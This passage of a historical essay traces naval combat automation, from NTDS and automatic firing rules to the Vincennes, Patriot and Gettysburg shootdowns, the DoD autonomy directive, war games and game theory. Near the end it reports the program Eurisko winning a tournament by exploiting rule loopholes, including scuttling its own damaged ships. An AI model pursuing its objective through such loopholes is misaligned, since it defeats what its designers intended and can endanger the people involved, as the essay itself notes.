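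But Swallow was an advocate explaining away a criticism, and the officers had given a reason of their own. An instant answer is difficult to argue with. While a CIC team works out which raid to engage first, the officer in charge hears parts of the reasoning, such as the height of one raid, doubts about the identity of another, or a gun that is already busy. He can object at any point. The computer gave him only the result. If he spent a minute checking it, an attacker at 600 knots would come 10 miles closer, so he had to either trust the recommendation or lose most of the time the computer had saved him.

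Swallow also made a more useful suggestion when he told visitors they could add new data or conditions and have the computer try again. An officer who did this twenty times would start to learn what the program took into account and what it ignored, such as the missile under aircraft B's wing. This is a good way to learn how far to trust its advice, but it has to be done in drills because nobody has time for it in an attack.

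### Moving the firing key

By early 1960 the project's officers were asking why a ship needed both NTDS and a separate weapons direction system. Both got information from the same search radars, and passing a target from one to the other took a few seconds. In May 1960 Stoutenburgh proposed merging them, and a Navy board agreed on condition that the extra program fit into the existing computers. In a guided-missile frigate, two NTDS consoles, a weapons control panel and a new converter would replace five consoles, six refrigerator-sized cabinets and an older converter. The change would remove 7,000 pounds of equipment from high in the ship and require two fewer people at battle stations. It would also put the missile firing key on NTDS equipment.

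| Task | First NTDS ships, 1961–62 | USS Wainwright, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the contact on the radar | Operator | Operator |
| Rank threats and propose weapons | NTDS program | NTDS program |
| Decide whether to engage | Officer | Officer |
| Work out when and where a missile could hit | Separate analog equipment | NTDS program |
| Check that the missile system is safe and ready | Separate analog equipment | NTDS program |
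| Choose the missile type, load and fire | Engagement controller at a separate console | Engagement controller at an NTDS panel |

The engagement controller still had to press the key, so the promise that NTDS would not fire by itself remained true. But nearly everything the controller knew before pressing it now came through the NTDS program, including whether the target was in range and whether the missile was ready. In the older ships, separate equipment could follow targets by itself, so a crew could still aim missiles when the program was not working. The Navy had originally kept the two systems apart for this reason. Merging them saved seconds in every engagement but made the missiles more dependent on the program.

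The board approved the merger in 1960, two years before the captains came to complain and well before the sea trial showed how often the programs failed. When the project assured the captains that no computer would fire their missiles, its engineers were already working to connect the firing key to a computer. The assurance wasn't dishonest, since a person would press the key either way. Still, a captain who later learned of the plan might reasonably have felt that he had not been told everything.

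The strongest resistance now came from inside the Navy's engineering offices. The Bureau of Naval Weapons had always been responsible for firing equipment and resented losing it to the Bureau of Ships. According to legend, one of its engineers put in for retirement when he heard about the key. Some of the bureau's officers demanded that Lieutenant Commander Joseph Randolph, who was designing the merged system, promise in writing to resign from the Navy if he failed, and he signed the letter.

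Randolph's firing program was small enough, but the programming center responsible for the rest of the frigate's software had a list of other features that would have filled the memory by themselves. The Wainwright's future captain, Robert Foreman, read the documentation, ranked every function from essential to unnecessary, and asked the center to cut from the bottom until the firing program fitted. In September 1965 the programmers brought the finished tapes to the ship. They expected weeks of new faults but had the program running without errors in three days. Randolph kept his commission, and the Wainwright entered service in January 1966.

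### Off Vietnam

In its first long wartime test, NTDS mostly kept track of friendly aircraft. From 1966 the Navy kept a ship about 30 miles off the coast of North Vietnam to identify everything flying over the Gulf of Tonkin, so that an enemy could not slip in among American aircraft returning to their carriers. The area covered about 50,000 square miles and held about 100 aircraft on average, with more than 300 during some strikes. The first cruisers to try the job plotted by hand and could not keep up. The cruiser Chicago, which had NTDS, took over on 15 June 1966 and succeeded. After that, the Navy gave the job only to ships with the system.

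This is better evidence than the sea trial, because ships with and without the computer attempted the same work with real aircraft. But the Chicago had also just come out of a long rebuilding, which may account for some of the difference. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Recollections Of the Late Rear Adm Peter Cullins* (2022), which doesn't come from Boslaugh, supports part of the story. It credits Cullins, an officer aboard the nuclear cruiser Long Beach, with a large part in introducing NTDS for fleet air defence on a deployment that began in November 1966. By Boslaugh's dates the Chicago had started months earlier, so this seems to overstate his role slightly.

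The computers could follow more aircraft than their operators could keep updated. One operator could keep about five tracks accurate for long, so a frigate with six operators could manage about 30. Even five frigates and a radar aircraft sharing their tracks could have followed 200 at best. Operators who were busy updating the tracks of friendly aircraft also had little time to look for new contacts, which were the most likely to be hostile.

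The remedy used a receiver that the ships already had. Friendly aircraft carried a transponder that answered a coded radio signal, and the receiver picked up the replies, which showed where each aircraft was. In the summer of 1966, five years after other captains had threatened to leave the computer off, captains on this duty asked headquarters for a way to send those positions into NTDS automatically. A prototype was ready early in 1967, and that December the captain of the frigate Belknap reported that it was "absolutely essential" for the work.

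They mostly wanted help with tracking. NTDS controllers guided thousands of aircraft, and Boslaugh estimates that over 90 per cent of these interceptions involved no fighting. A controller might direct a fighter short of fuel to a tanker, or a helicopter to a pilot in the sea. Larry Nowell, a chief petty officer who served in the Mahan and the Chicago, controlled more than 1,500 interceptions, of which just over 100 were in combat and 13 ended with an enemy aircraft shot down. The computers had so little memory that the project devised a way to load parts of the program from tape only when the crew needed them. Boslaugh gives TEWA (threat evaluation and weapon assignment) as an example of a part that a ship could do without for a while when it had many aircraft to track but no enemy to fight.

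On the night of 19 July 1972, the frigate Biddle fought one of the few engagements in which the outcome depended on how quickly somebody decided to fire. Lieutenant Ralph Muse was in charge of the combat information center (CIC). One of the two fighters protecting the ship had left to escort a damaged aircraft, and the fleet's command center had turned down his request for replacements. Translators listening to North Vietnamese radio told him to check the area south of Hanoi. His weapons coordinator found two contacts over the water, heading straight for the ship, and locked the missile radars on to the first within seconds. The contacts were less than nine miles away when the crew received a warning that a fighter's fire-control radar was trained on the Biddle. Muse called the captain to the CIC but knew he could not wait for him or radio the fleet for permission, so he ordered two missiles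 fired. By the time the captain arrived, the crew were ready to fire again. The first aircraft disappeared from the radar and the second turned back.

About fifteen minutes later, three more came in very low at 500 knots. The operators first saw them at seven miles, about 50 seconds away. The missile radars had trouble locking on to aircraft so close to the water, and the captain ordered the guns to fire a barrage at the horizon. The crew thought they had probably shot down one or two. The last flew directly over the ship without doing any damage, and nobody knows why.

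The captains of 1962 had feared that a computer would take the decision to fire away from them. Aboard the Biddle, a lieutenant named Muse made the first decision because the captain had no time to walk to the combat information center. The equipment helped Muse aim quickly, but he identified the aircraft himself from what the translators had overheard, the contacts' course and the radar warning.

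A few months earlier, the crew of the frigate Sterett had come closer to acting on a machine's judgement. They were leaving the coast with three other ships after an air attack when they detected two small, fast surface contacts. While the missile fire-control radar was tracking one of them, it suddenly shifted to something in the air. Its designers had programmed it to treat anything rising from a surface contact as a missile and lock on automatically. The crew also picked up a signal they took for the homing radar of a Soviet-built anti-ship missile. They fired two missiles, heard explosions in the clouds and saw the target vanish from the radar.

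The crew believed that they had shot down a missile with a missile, which no ship had done before. Analysts later doubted it, mainly because they thought North Vietnam had no such weapon at the time. If the analysts were right, an automatic rule had pointed the ship's radar at something else, and the crew, with seconds to decide, had accepted that it was a missile. Crews could also make that kind of mistake without NTDS. On the night of 4 August 1964, the destroyers Maddox and Turner Joy fired for two hours at what their radar operators thought were torpedo boats, but a later investigation found that no boats had been there.

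## Letting the ship fire: automatic engagement and mistaken identity

The Biddle's crew had about 50 seconds between first seeing three low aircraft and having them overhead. An anti-ship missile can leave a crew less time because it flies a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides it until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect it is roughly 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 18 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27 km away.

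The missile covers 27 km in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, and in about 32 seconds at 850 metres a second. The table compares both times with the steps of a human decision.

| Step | Seconds since first sight | Slower missile is at | Faster missile is at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms a track | 10 | 24 km | 18.5 km |
| Crew check its identity | 20 | 21 km | 10 km |
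| Captain hears the report and decides | 30 | 18 km | 1.5 km |
| Crew carry out the order and launch | 47 | 13 km | It hit 15 seconds ago |

The first three durations are invented, but the last step is real. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that, aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes, 17 seconds passed between the captain turning the firing key and the first missile leaving. An officer took three seconds to select the missile, and an operator took another eleven to assign a guidance radar, confirm the order by voice and authorise firing.

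The crew facing the slower missile can launch in time and may get a second shot. The crew facing the faster one reach their decision less than two seconds before it hits. Even if they halved the time each step takes, they would launch with the missile 7 km and eight seconds away, which may still be too late. Better computers can shorten the first and last steps but not the captain's ten seconds, so against the faster missile the captain has to decide before it appears.

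### Deciding in advance

Much of the machinery for automatic fire dates from the 1960s. Naval weapons engineers then assumed that a digital computer could not aim a weapon, because aiming takes many calculations at once and the computer does them one at a time. Boslaugh recounts in *Legacy of NTDS* how the engineer Andrew Sheetz worked out that a fast enough computer could keep up anyway. In 1963 another engineer, John Slaughter, had a Naval Tactical Data System computer pointing a three-inch anti-aircraft gun and its radar. The computer moved the gun much as an autopilot moves a rudder and corrected for the rolling of a simulated ship, but it did not decide whether the target was an enemy.

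The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began to install in 1980, also makes a crude version of that decision. It is a fast-firing 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it detects an approaching object, calculates from the object's speed and direction whether it threatens the ship, and opens fire without a further order. The gun hits reliably only within about a mile. The slower missile in the table crosses that mile in about five seconds and the faster one in two, so an order given then would come too late.

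Officers decide when the gun may operate this way. On 3 July 1988, one of the Vincennes's two Phalanx guns was out of order. According to the Department of Defense, the other was in its automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on, so it could search for targets but not shoot at them.

Aegis, the combat system that succeeded NTDS on cruisers and destroyers, links a powerful radar to computers and long-range missiles. A crew can run it so that a person orders every launch, as the Vincennes's crew did. They can also write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, and have the system act on them. One rule aboard the Vincennes labeled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they were at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. In the system's most automatic setting, a rule can instead make it launch missiles at any track that meets the rule's conditions unless somebody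 stops it, which is the third degree of delegation.

Suppose a captain sets the system to fire at anything within 25 km that is lower than 30 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and heading for the ship. A sea-skimming missile meets all four conditions, but an airliner or a helicopter doesn't. The captain wrote the rule in advance, with time to think and other officers to consult, so it may well reflect better judgement than anyone could manage in half a minute during an attack.

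But he had to foresee everything that might meet the conditions, including a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a dead radio. He also has to remember that the rule is on. The Royal Majesty's officers left a depth alarm at its harbour setting until the ship ran aground, and a firing rule left on by mistake could do much more harm.

Keeping automatic weapons switched off is dangerous too. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The US then revised its instructions to commanders in the Persian Gulf, stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

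### A good test and a rare enemy

Any decision to fire, whether made by an officer or by an automatic rule, depends on separating hostile contacts from harmless ones. A test might flag 99 per cent of hostile contacts and only 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, then 100,000 contacts include 100 hostile ones, and the test would flag 99 of those along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be for hostile contacts.

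If half the contacts are hostile, the same test flags 49,500 enemies and 500 others, and an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time. In general, where p is the share of contacts that are hostile,

chance that an alarm is right = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p))

A crew deciding how far to trust an alarm needs to consider both the quality of the equipment and the likely number of enemies nearby, which can change within an hour.

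A second test helps a great deal. In the first case, a contact that fails two such tests is hostile about 91 per cent of the time if the tests' errors are independent. They are not independent if two operators have heard each other's reports, or if the same faulty receiver feeds both displays.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airliner was 27 minutes late, and the airfield also served military aircraft. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

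The ship's radar had followed the flight from the runway. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty recovered the recordings, which show that the Aegis system correctly tracked an aircraft climbing steadily through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, inside its assigned air corridor. Aegis also correctly recorded the aircraft's transponder replies to the ship's coded queries, which throughout gave a number in the mode that civilian aircraft use.

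The crew believed they were tracking an F-14 fighter. An operator had seen and announced a reply in a military mode that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment queried only the range he had set by hand, and he had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The main computer never attached it to the airliner's track, but another operator manually labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

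Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. One officer stood up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Near the end, another sailor kept reporting, eventually at a shout, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on the air threat passed this report on without checking the readout in front of him, and Rogers turned the key to fire. The officer later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

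About 18 miles away, sailors aboard the frigate USS Sides read the civilian code and watched the aircraft climb. Two of them thought it was a regular airline flight, and their captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. But people, as well as a computer, could have identified the aircraft correctly at the time.

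The usual traffic from Bandar Abbas also made an airliner more likely than a fighter. Iran had scheduled ten civilian flights from there that day, while F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day, without attacking anyone. Rogers had reasons to discount those figures. The aircraft was heading for his ship during a gunfight, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same field during a battle in April, and intelligence reports had predicted an attack over the holiday weekend.

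However, the aircraft's silence after repeated radio warnings, which the crew treated as important confirmation, was very weak evidence. More than half of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and the Navy's briefing for arriving ships had said that neither Iranians nor airliners would answer there, so the crew should have expected silence from either. An airliner could have answered on the civilian distress frequency, but its pilot was busy with the climb and two sets of controllers, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant.

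The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of them might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crist's view is more convincing. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire, so he was evidently still open to persuasion, and a report that it was climbing would have given him a reason to keep waiting.

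Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* described Navy officers who had feared for weeks that the incident would discredit Aegis. They were relieved when the inquiry concluded that the system had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. Both conclusions seem right, but the design also contributed to the mistake. The query range did not move with the aircraft the operator had selected, and the large screens could not show altitude. Crowe himself recommended displaying whether a contact was climbing or descending.

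The crew may also have read the speed of the wrong aircraft because a track number was reused. The Vincennes's computer first assigned the airliner track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the Sides. A few minutes later, a British ship's data link gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen something flying at 448 knots. Two members of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, which it never did. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link because the two aircraft never shared a number at the same time, but an operator could still have asked for the wrong number. The matching speeds suggest this happened but don't prove it.

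Crowe repeated the crew's mistakes when he first described the engagement to the public. He said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

An automatic launch rule would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Local orders required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Under a rule to fire at any assumed enemy that came within ten miles on a closing course, the ship would also have shot down Flight 655. A rule that required the aircraft to be descending before the ship fired, or that excluded anything answering with a civilian code, would have let it pass, although an attacker who knew of the rule could have imitated an airliner. After the shootdown, Crist ordered his staff to correct the guidance on labels.

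### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a land-based missile system, but its crews face much the same problem as a ship's. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, found that the computers had misclassified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

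The second was presumably the Tornado, since US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired "in perceived self-defense", as Aviation Week reported. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) says the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide. They saw little of the evidence themselves. Patriot's computers show their conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and the Defense Science Board says the Army had trained operators to trust the software. People fired at the Tornado, but they relied on the computer's conclusion and had little information to check it against.

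Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder. The board said the military's whole system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also said a battery could be "very much alone", with little information from other radars, and admitted there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

The numbers resemble the first case in the base-rate example. In 30 days the Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, applied once to each sortie, would have flagged about 410 friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. Patriot did far better. The board reckoned that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and they shot down two.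 But the batteries engaged only eleven targets in all, so nearly one in five was friendly.

SpaceNews interpreted the board's findings as saying that the Pentagon had given Patriot too much autonomy. That reading is fair but incomplete, because the board also called the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements clearly worked, the ninth probably did, and no ballistic missile harmed coalition forces. The largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but the Army used it while many friendly aircraft were flying overhead.

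The board recommended giving the operators more control. It also predicted that future crews would face missiles and aircraft together, which would leave them less time to use that control. Switching between automatic and manual operation as the traffic changes might avoid this problem, but someone would have to notice the change and make the switch.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

The problem was different on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, where much of the equipment the crew used to identify aircraft was not working properly. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the ship was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, defending against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 fighters that were returning to land on the carrier. The first missile destroyed its target just after the two crew members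 ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to Janes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain decided to fire. Investigators called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and wrong given the information available to him, but also found that people at several levels could have prevented it.

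The system for querying transponders had been failing in several ways for weeks. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had faults. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was not working, and they thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

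That mistaken confidence changed what an unanswered query meant. Suppose a crew think a contact is as likely to be a missile as a friendly jet. If 99 per cent of friendly jets answer a query and missiles never do, a contact that doesn't answer is 99 per cent likely to be a missile. If a fault silences half the friendly jets, that likelihood falls to 67 per cent. The crew get the same silence in both cases, so they can't tell which calculation applies unless somebody has told them about the fault.

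Joint training might have exposed some of this. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. The captain was surprised to learn that strike jets had been assigned to hunt drones, and called his superiors to say so. SeaWaves, which carries the Navy's own summary, also lists the lack of joint training first.

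Other people realised the mistake quickly. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a radio circuit. A legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile. The group's battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy relieved the captain about a month later. It then found that other ships had the same identification fault. Officials told reporters that the software problem ran "across the board" and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. As with the Yorktown's database, the Navy could hold one person responsible but still had to repair the defect in its other ships.

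### When to believe the machine

The Vincennes is the best case for relying on the computer, because its data were right and the crew convinced themselves otherwise. The Patriot shootdowns favour giving people more control, but only if they have another source of information, since an operator who sees only the system's icon adds nothing but delay. The Gettysburg supports neither side, because its equipment failed to recognise two friendly aircraft and the people who should have doubted the equipment assumed it was working.

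In all three cases, somebody nearby knew what the contact really was: the sailors aboard the Sides, the pilots, and the staff on another circuit. This is a reason to connect crews and systems to more independent sources before debating who should fire. It is also a reason to design displays that show how a contact got its label, because "F-14" looked the same on a screen whether it was based on a visual sighting or on one stray reply.

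Lack of time does not excuse the shooting down of Flight 655. Rogers had nearly four minutes, which was long enough for someone to check the aircraft's altitude on a console. The argument that a ship must fire automatically because people are too slow applies to sea-skimming missiles. These are also the easiest targets to describe in a rule, because so few harmless things fly five metres above the water straight at a warship. The argument is weak for an aircraft at 12,000 feet, and a jet descending to land on a carrier is a difficult case between the two.

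These cases can't show which is more accurate overall. Navies and armies investigate at length when they shoot down the wrong aircraft, but briefly, if at all, when they hit the right missile. By the time of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in little over a year. A fair comparison would need records of every engagement and every contact that crews correctly left alone.

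### Judgement "appropriate" to the weapon

The January 2023 version of the US defence department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces use it.

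The directive does not require that senior review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select objects and not people as targets. This exemption covers a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. It makes sense against a missile that arrives in 32 seconds, because an officer can only exercise useful judgement beforehand.

The word "appropriate" is vague, and the standard concerns how much judgement people can exercise, not how good their information is. The Vincennes would have met it easily, because one person identified the aircraft, another reported its height, a third advised the captain, and the captain turned the key.

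## War games and battle plans: whether a computer can choose the plan

A battle plan covers a whole fight, not just one decision about whether to fire on a contact. Navies can't test most of their plans in battle, so they rehearse them in war games, where officers command imaginary forces on a map or screen.

A computer can do three jobs in war games and battle planning. It can score the moves by working out who detects whom and which shots hit. It can choose the moves for one fleet or both. It can also write a plan for real forces to carry out. These jobs need different abilities, so a computer that scores a battle perfectly may be unable to suggest a move.

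### The simulator at Newport

In 1945 the staff of the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, looked at an electronic trainer for combat information center teams. It was too limited for their war games, which they played on a board, but it gave them the idea of a machine that could simulate a naval war. That June they asked the Navy to build one. The caption to the Naval War College's photograph *NWC wargame 1958* describes the Navy Electronic Warfare Simulator as "newly installed" that year.

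*Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a textbook by an analyst on the College's staff, explains how the simulator worked. It filled a three-storey wing. Each of the two sides, Green and White, had ten command rooms and up to 24 moving forces. A force could be one ship, submarine or aircraft, or a group of them. Umpires followed every force on a screen fifteen feet square, while the players saw only what their own forces could detect.

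Suppose a Green player commanding a cruiser sees a blip on the scope. The player touches it with a light-sensitive probe, and a panel shows whatever the cruiser could have learned about the contact. The player selects a weapon and presses the firing key, and a bell rings in the White command room. The damage computer uses the chance of a hit at that range to determine whether the shot hits, and if it does, reduces the target's remaining effectiveness. A destroyer with a top speed of 32 knots can go no faster than 24 knots once its effectiveness falls to 75 per cent.

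The players made all the decisions in this exchange, and the machine did the scoring, which was crude. The damage computer accounted for range but not the target's angle. It gave no damage for a near miss, so it couldn't assess the damage from a nuclear weapon that exploded some distance from a ship, which was a serious gap in the 1960s. If players fired on their own side, a light warned the umpires, who then had to find out which force the players had fired at.

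The College used the simulator less when students played higher ranks. When they played captains of single ships, the simulator did nearly everything. When they played admirals commanding task groups, College staff played the captains under them, reported what those captains would have seen, and rarely used the damage computer. McHugh considered this more realistic because admirals don't steer ships.

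Another reason was probably that a campaign is harder to put into numbers than a duel. McHugh (1967), in *Staff and Faculty*, lists the College's early games as a duel between two battleships, a tactical game between two fleets, and a strategic game covering a whole campaign. A duel depends mostly on ranges and hit rates, which a navy can measure, but a campaign also depends on what governments will tolerate and how tired the crews are, and nobody had figures for those.

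War games run by human umpires could also be seriously biased. Japanese officers rehearsed their attack in a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. When the rules gave an unwelcome result, somebody sometimes replaced it, always in Japan's favour, and the planners became far too optimistic. A computer would not alter results to please an admiral, but an admiral could still overrule it, as he could an umpire. The Newport simulator let the umpires change its damage results.

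### Computers that played both sides

By early 1966 American military studies were using about 75 programs that simulated an entire conflict without human players. Programmers wrote rules for both sides' decisions, loaded data on the forces and started the program. One program simulated a global nuclear war in about two hours.

These programs were useful mainly because they could repeat the same battle many times. McHugh reprints an example in which each of ten bombers has a 20 per cent chance of surviving its flight. A program that works with averages reports two survivors every time, but if the program draws a random number for each bomber, the result can vary from run to run. Over many runs, no bomber survives in about 11 per cent of cases, and four or more survive in about 12 per cent. A commander whose plan needs at least one bomber to get through would want to know the risk of losing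 all ten, which can't be seen from the average alone.

An analyst can then change one thing, such as the bombers' altitude, and run the series again. This is a good way to compare two plans that people have already written, but only against an enemy who follows the programmers' rules. An early description of the College's games attributed their power to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", which these programs lacked. An umpire also could not step in if something happened that the programmers had not foreseen.

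Games between people had a milder form of the same fault. Both teams usually planned the American way and valued ships and lives as Americans did, so the game tested American officers against each other. An American officer playing a Soviet admiral could at least try to think like one, but a program could imitate one only if somebody had first described how Soviet admirals thought.

### The Bismarck Sea

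Game theory offers a way to choose a plan without predicting what the enemy will do. It is the mathematics of choices whose results also depend on what an opponent chooses. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, applied it to two decisions of the Second World War. The better known decision concerns a Japanese convoy that sailed in early 1943 from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea.

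The convoy could pass north or south of New Britain, and either route took three days. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces, could concentrate his search on one route. In *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, Bainbridge (2016) writes that clouds would hide a convoy on the northern route for the first day, while the southern route would be clear throughout, and that Kenney would lose a day moving his aircraft if he guarded the wrong route.

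These conditions determine how many days he could bomb the convoy. If both sides went north, he would lose one of the three days to cloud, leaving two. If he searched north and the convoy went south, he would lose a day to the move, again leaving two. If he searched south and the convoy went north, he would lose one day to cloud and another to the move, leaving one. If both went south, he would have all three.

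| Kenney's choice | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south | Kenney's worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Search south | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day |

Kenney wants as many days of bombing as possible. Searching north guarantees him two, while searching south guarantees only one. The Japanese commander wants as few as possible. He faces at most two days if he goes north, but could face three if he goes south. Both should therefore choose north. Neither would gain by switching to south alone, because Kenney would drop from two days to one and the convoy would still face two.

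Bainbridge reaches the same answer but says the table alone shows no best choice for Kenney, because each row adds up to four days. Adding up a row treats the two routes as equally likely. Kenney did not need to assume this, because north is already the better choice in the column of worst results.

American doctrine told commanders to plan for what the enemy was able to do, and not for what they thought he intended. Choosing the best of the worst results follows that advice. Haywood called the doctrine conservative and pointed out that game theory also shows the risk of departing from it. If Kenney believed there was a probability p that the convoy would go south, searching south would give him on average

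1 × (1 − p) + 3 × p = 1 + 2p days

This is more than the two days he could get in the north only if p is above one half, so he would have to think the southern route more likely than not before gambling on it. If he was wrong, he would lose half his bombing time.

A computer could solve this table instantly, but a person could also solve it with a pencil. The hard part was filling it in. The Allies learned from intercepted radio messages that a convoy was coming, where it was going and when it would sail. Somebody also had to forecast the weather, work out how long the aircraft would take to move, and judge that the convoy had too few escorts to split up.

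The solution is sensitive to these inputs, and a change in one day's weather would be enough to alter the computer's advice to go north. If the forecast had been for clear skies in the north as well, Kenney would have had three days of bombing after a correct guess and two after a wrong one, whichever route the convoy took. Each side could then exploit a predictable plan by the other, so the best strategy for both would be to choose north or south at random, with equal chances. This would give an average of 2.5 days of bombing.

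Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. Haywood thought the idea presented more difficulties but might be useful, particularly to the commanders of small units. That seems sensible, because a patrol leader who picks a route every night benefits from being unpredictable. An admiral who loses a convoy after choosing a plan at random will find the decision hard to explain, even if choosing at random was correct.

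Both commanders went north in 1943, as the theory predicts, but that doesn't show that Kenney reached his choice the way the theory describes. Japanese convoys to Lae regularly used the northern route, so he could have chosen it from habit or simple observation. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, a later article in the same field, says that facts revealed long after Haywood wrote bear on the core of his analysis. Those facts most likely concern codebreaking, since the Allies' successes stayed secret for decades. If a decoded message had given Kenney the route, he would only have had to compare two days of bombing with one, and he would still have searched north.

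The table's measure is also wrong, or at least incomplete, because it treats damage as proportional to days of bombing. In the battle, the skill of Kenney's crews mattered far more than whether they had two days or three. They used low-level attacks that they had rehearsed on a wreck in harbour, and two massed raids on 3 March nearly wiped out the convoy. All eight transports and four of the eight destroyers sank, and only about 1,200 of the roughly 6,900 soldiers aboard reached Lae.

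The best Japanese plan was therefore probably not to send the convoy at all, an option the table leaves out. After the battle, Japan stopped trying to reinforce Lae by ship. A computer given those two routes would have recommended the northern one, which was correct by its objective, and the convoy would still have sailed into a disaster. Someone had to ask whether reinforcing Lae was worth two days of bombing.

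### The program that won a fleet tournament

A computer can also help invent the options. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a national tournament for a science-fiction game called *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships within a budget of a trillion credits, trading speed against armour and a few large weapons against many small ones. Lenat had never played the game. He gave the rules to his program Eurisko, which varied the designs, simulated battles between them, and looked for rules of thumb that led to better fleets.

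Experienced players mostly brought a moderate number of fast, powerful ships. Eurisko's fleet had nearly a hundred ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The other entrants thought it looked absurd, but it won the tournament.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat and Eurisko won again. Damaged ships now slowed the rest of a fleet, so Eurisko destroyed its own damaged ships. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournament if he entered a third time, and he withdrew.

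Lenat did not claim that the program had won by itself. Eurisko searched widely, while he regularly went through its results, threw out bad ideas and steered it towards promising ones. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko about 40, though these figures can only be a guess, and thought that neither could have won alone.

The victories show that a program can find good plans that experienced people have overlooked, partly because it isn't limited by their assumptions about what a fleet should look like. They are weaker evidence that a program could plan a real battle. Eurisko could test its fleets under the exact rules of the tournament, but a military program has to test its plans in a model of war that will be wrong in places. Exploiting a loophole in the tournament rules was a legitimate way to win, whereas a plan that exploits a loophole in a model of war may depend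 on something real ships can't do.

Destroying the damaged ships also killed no one, because they had no crews. A real navy would have to tell the program that its ships carry people, and decide how to weigh their lives against speed.

### Plans in ten seconds

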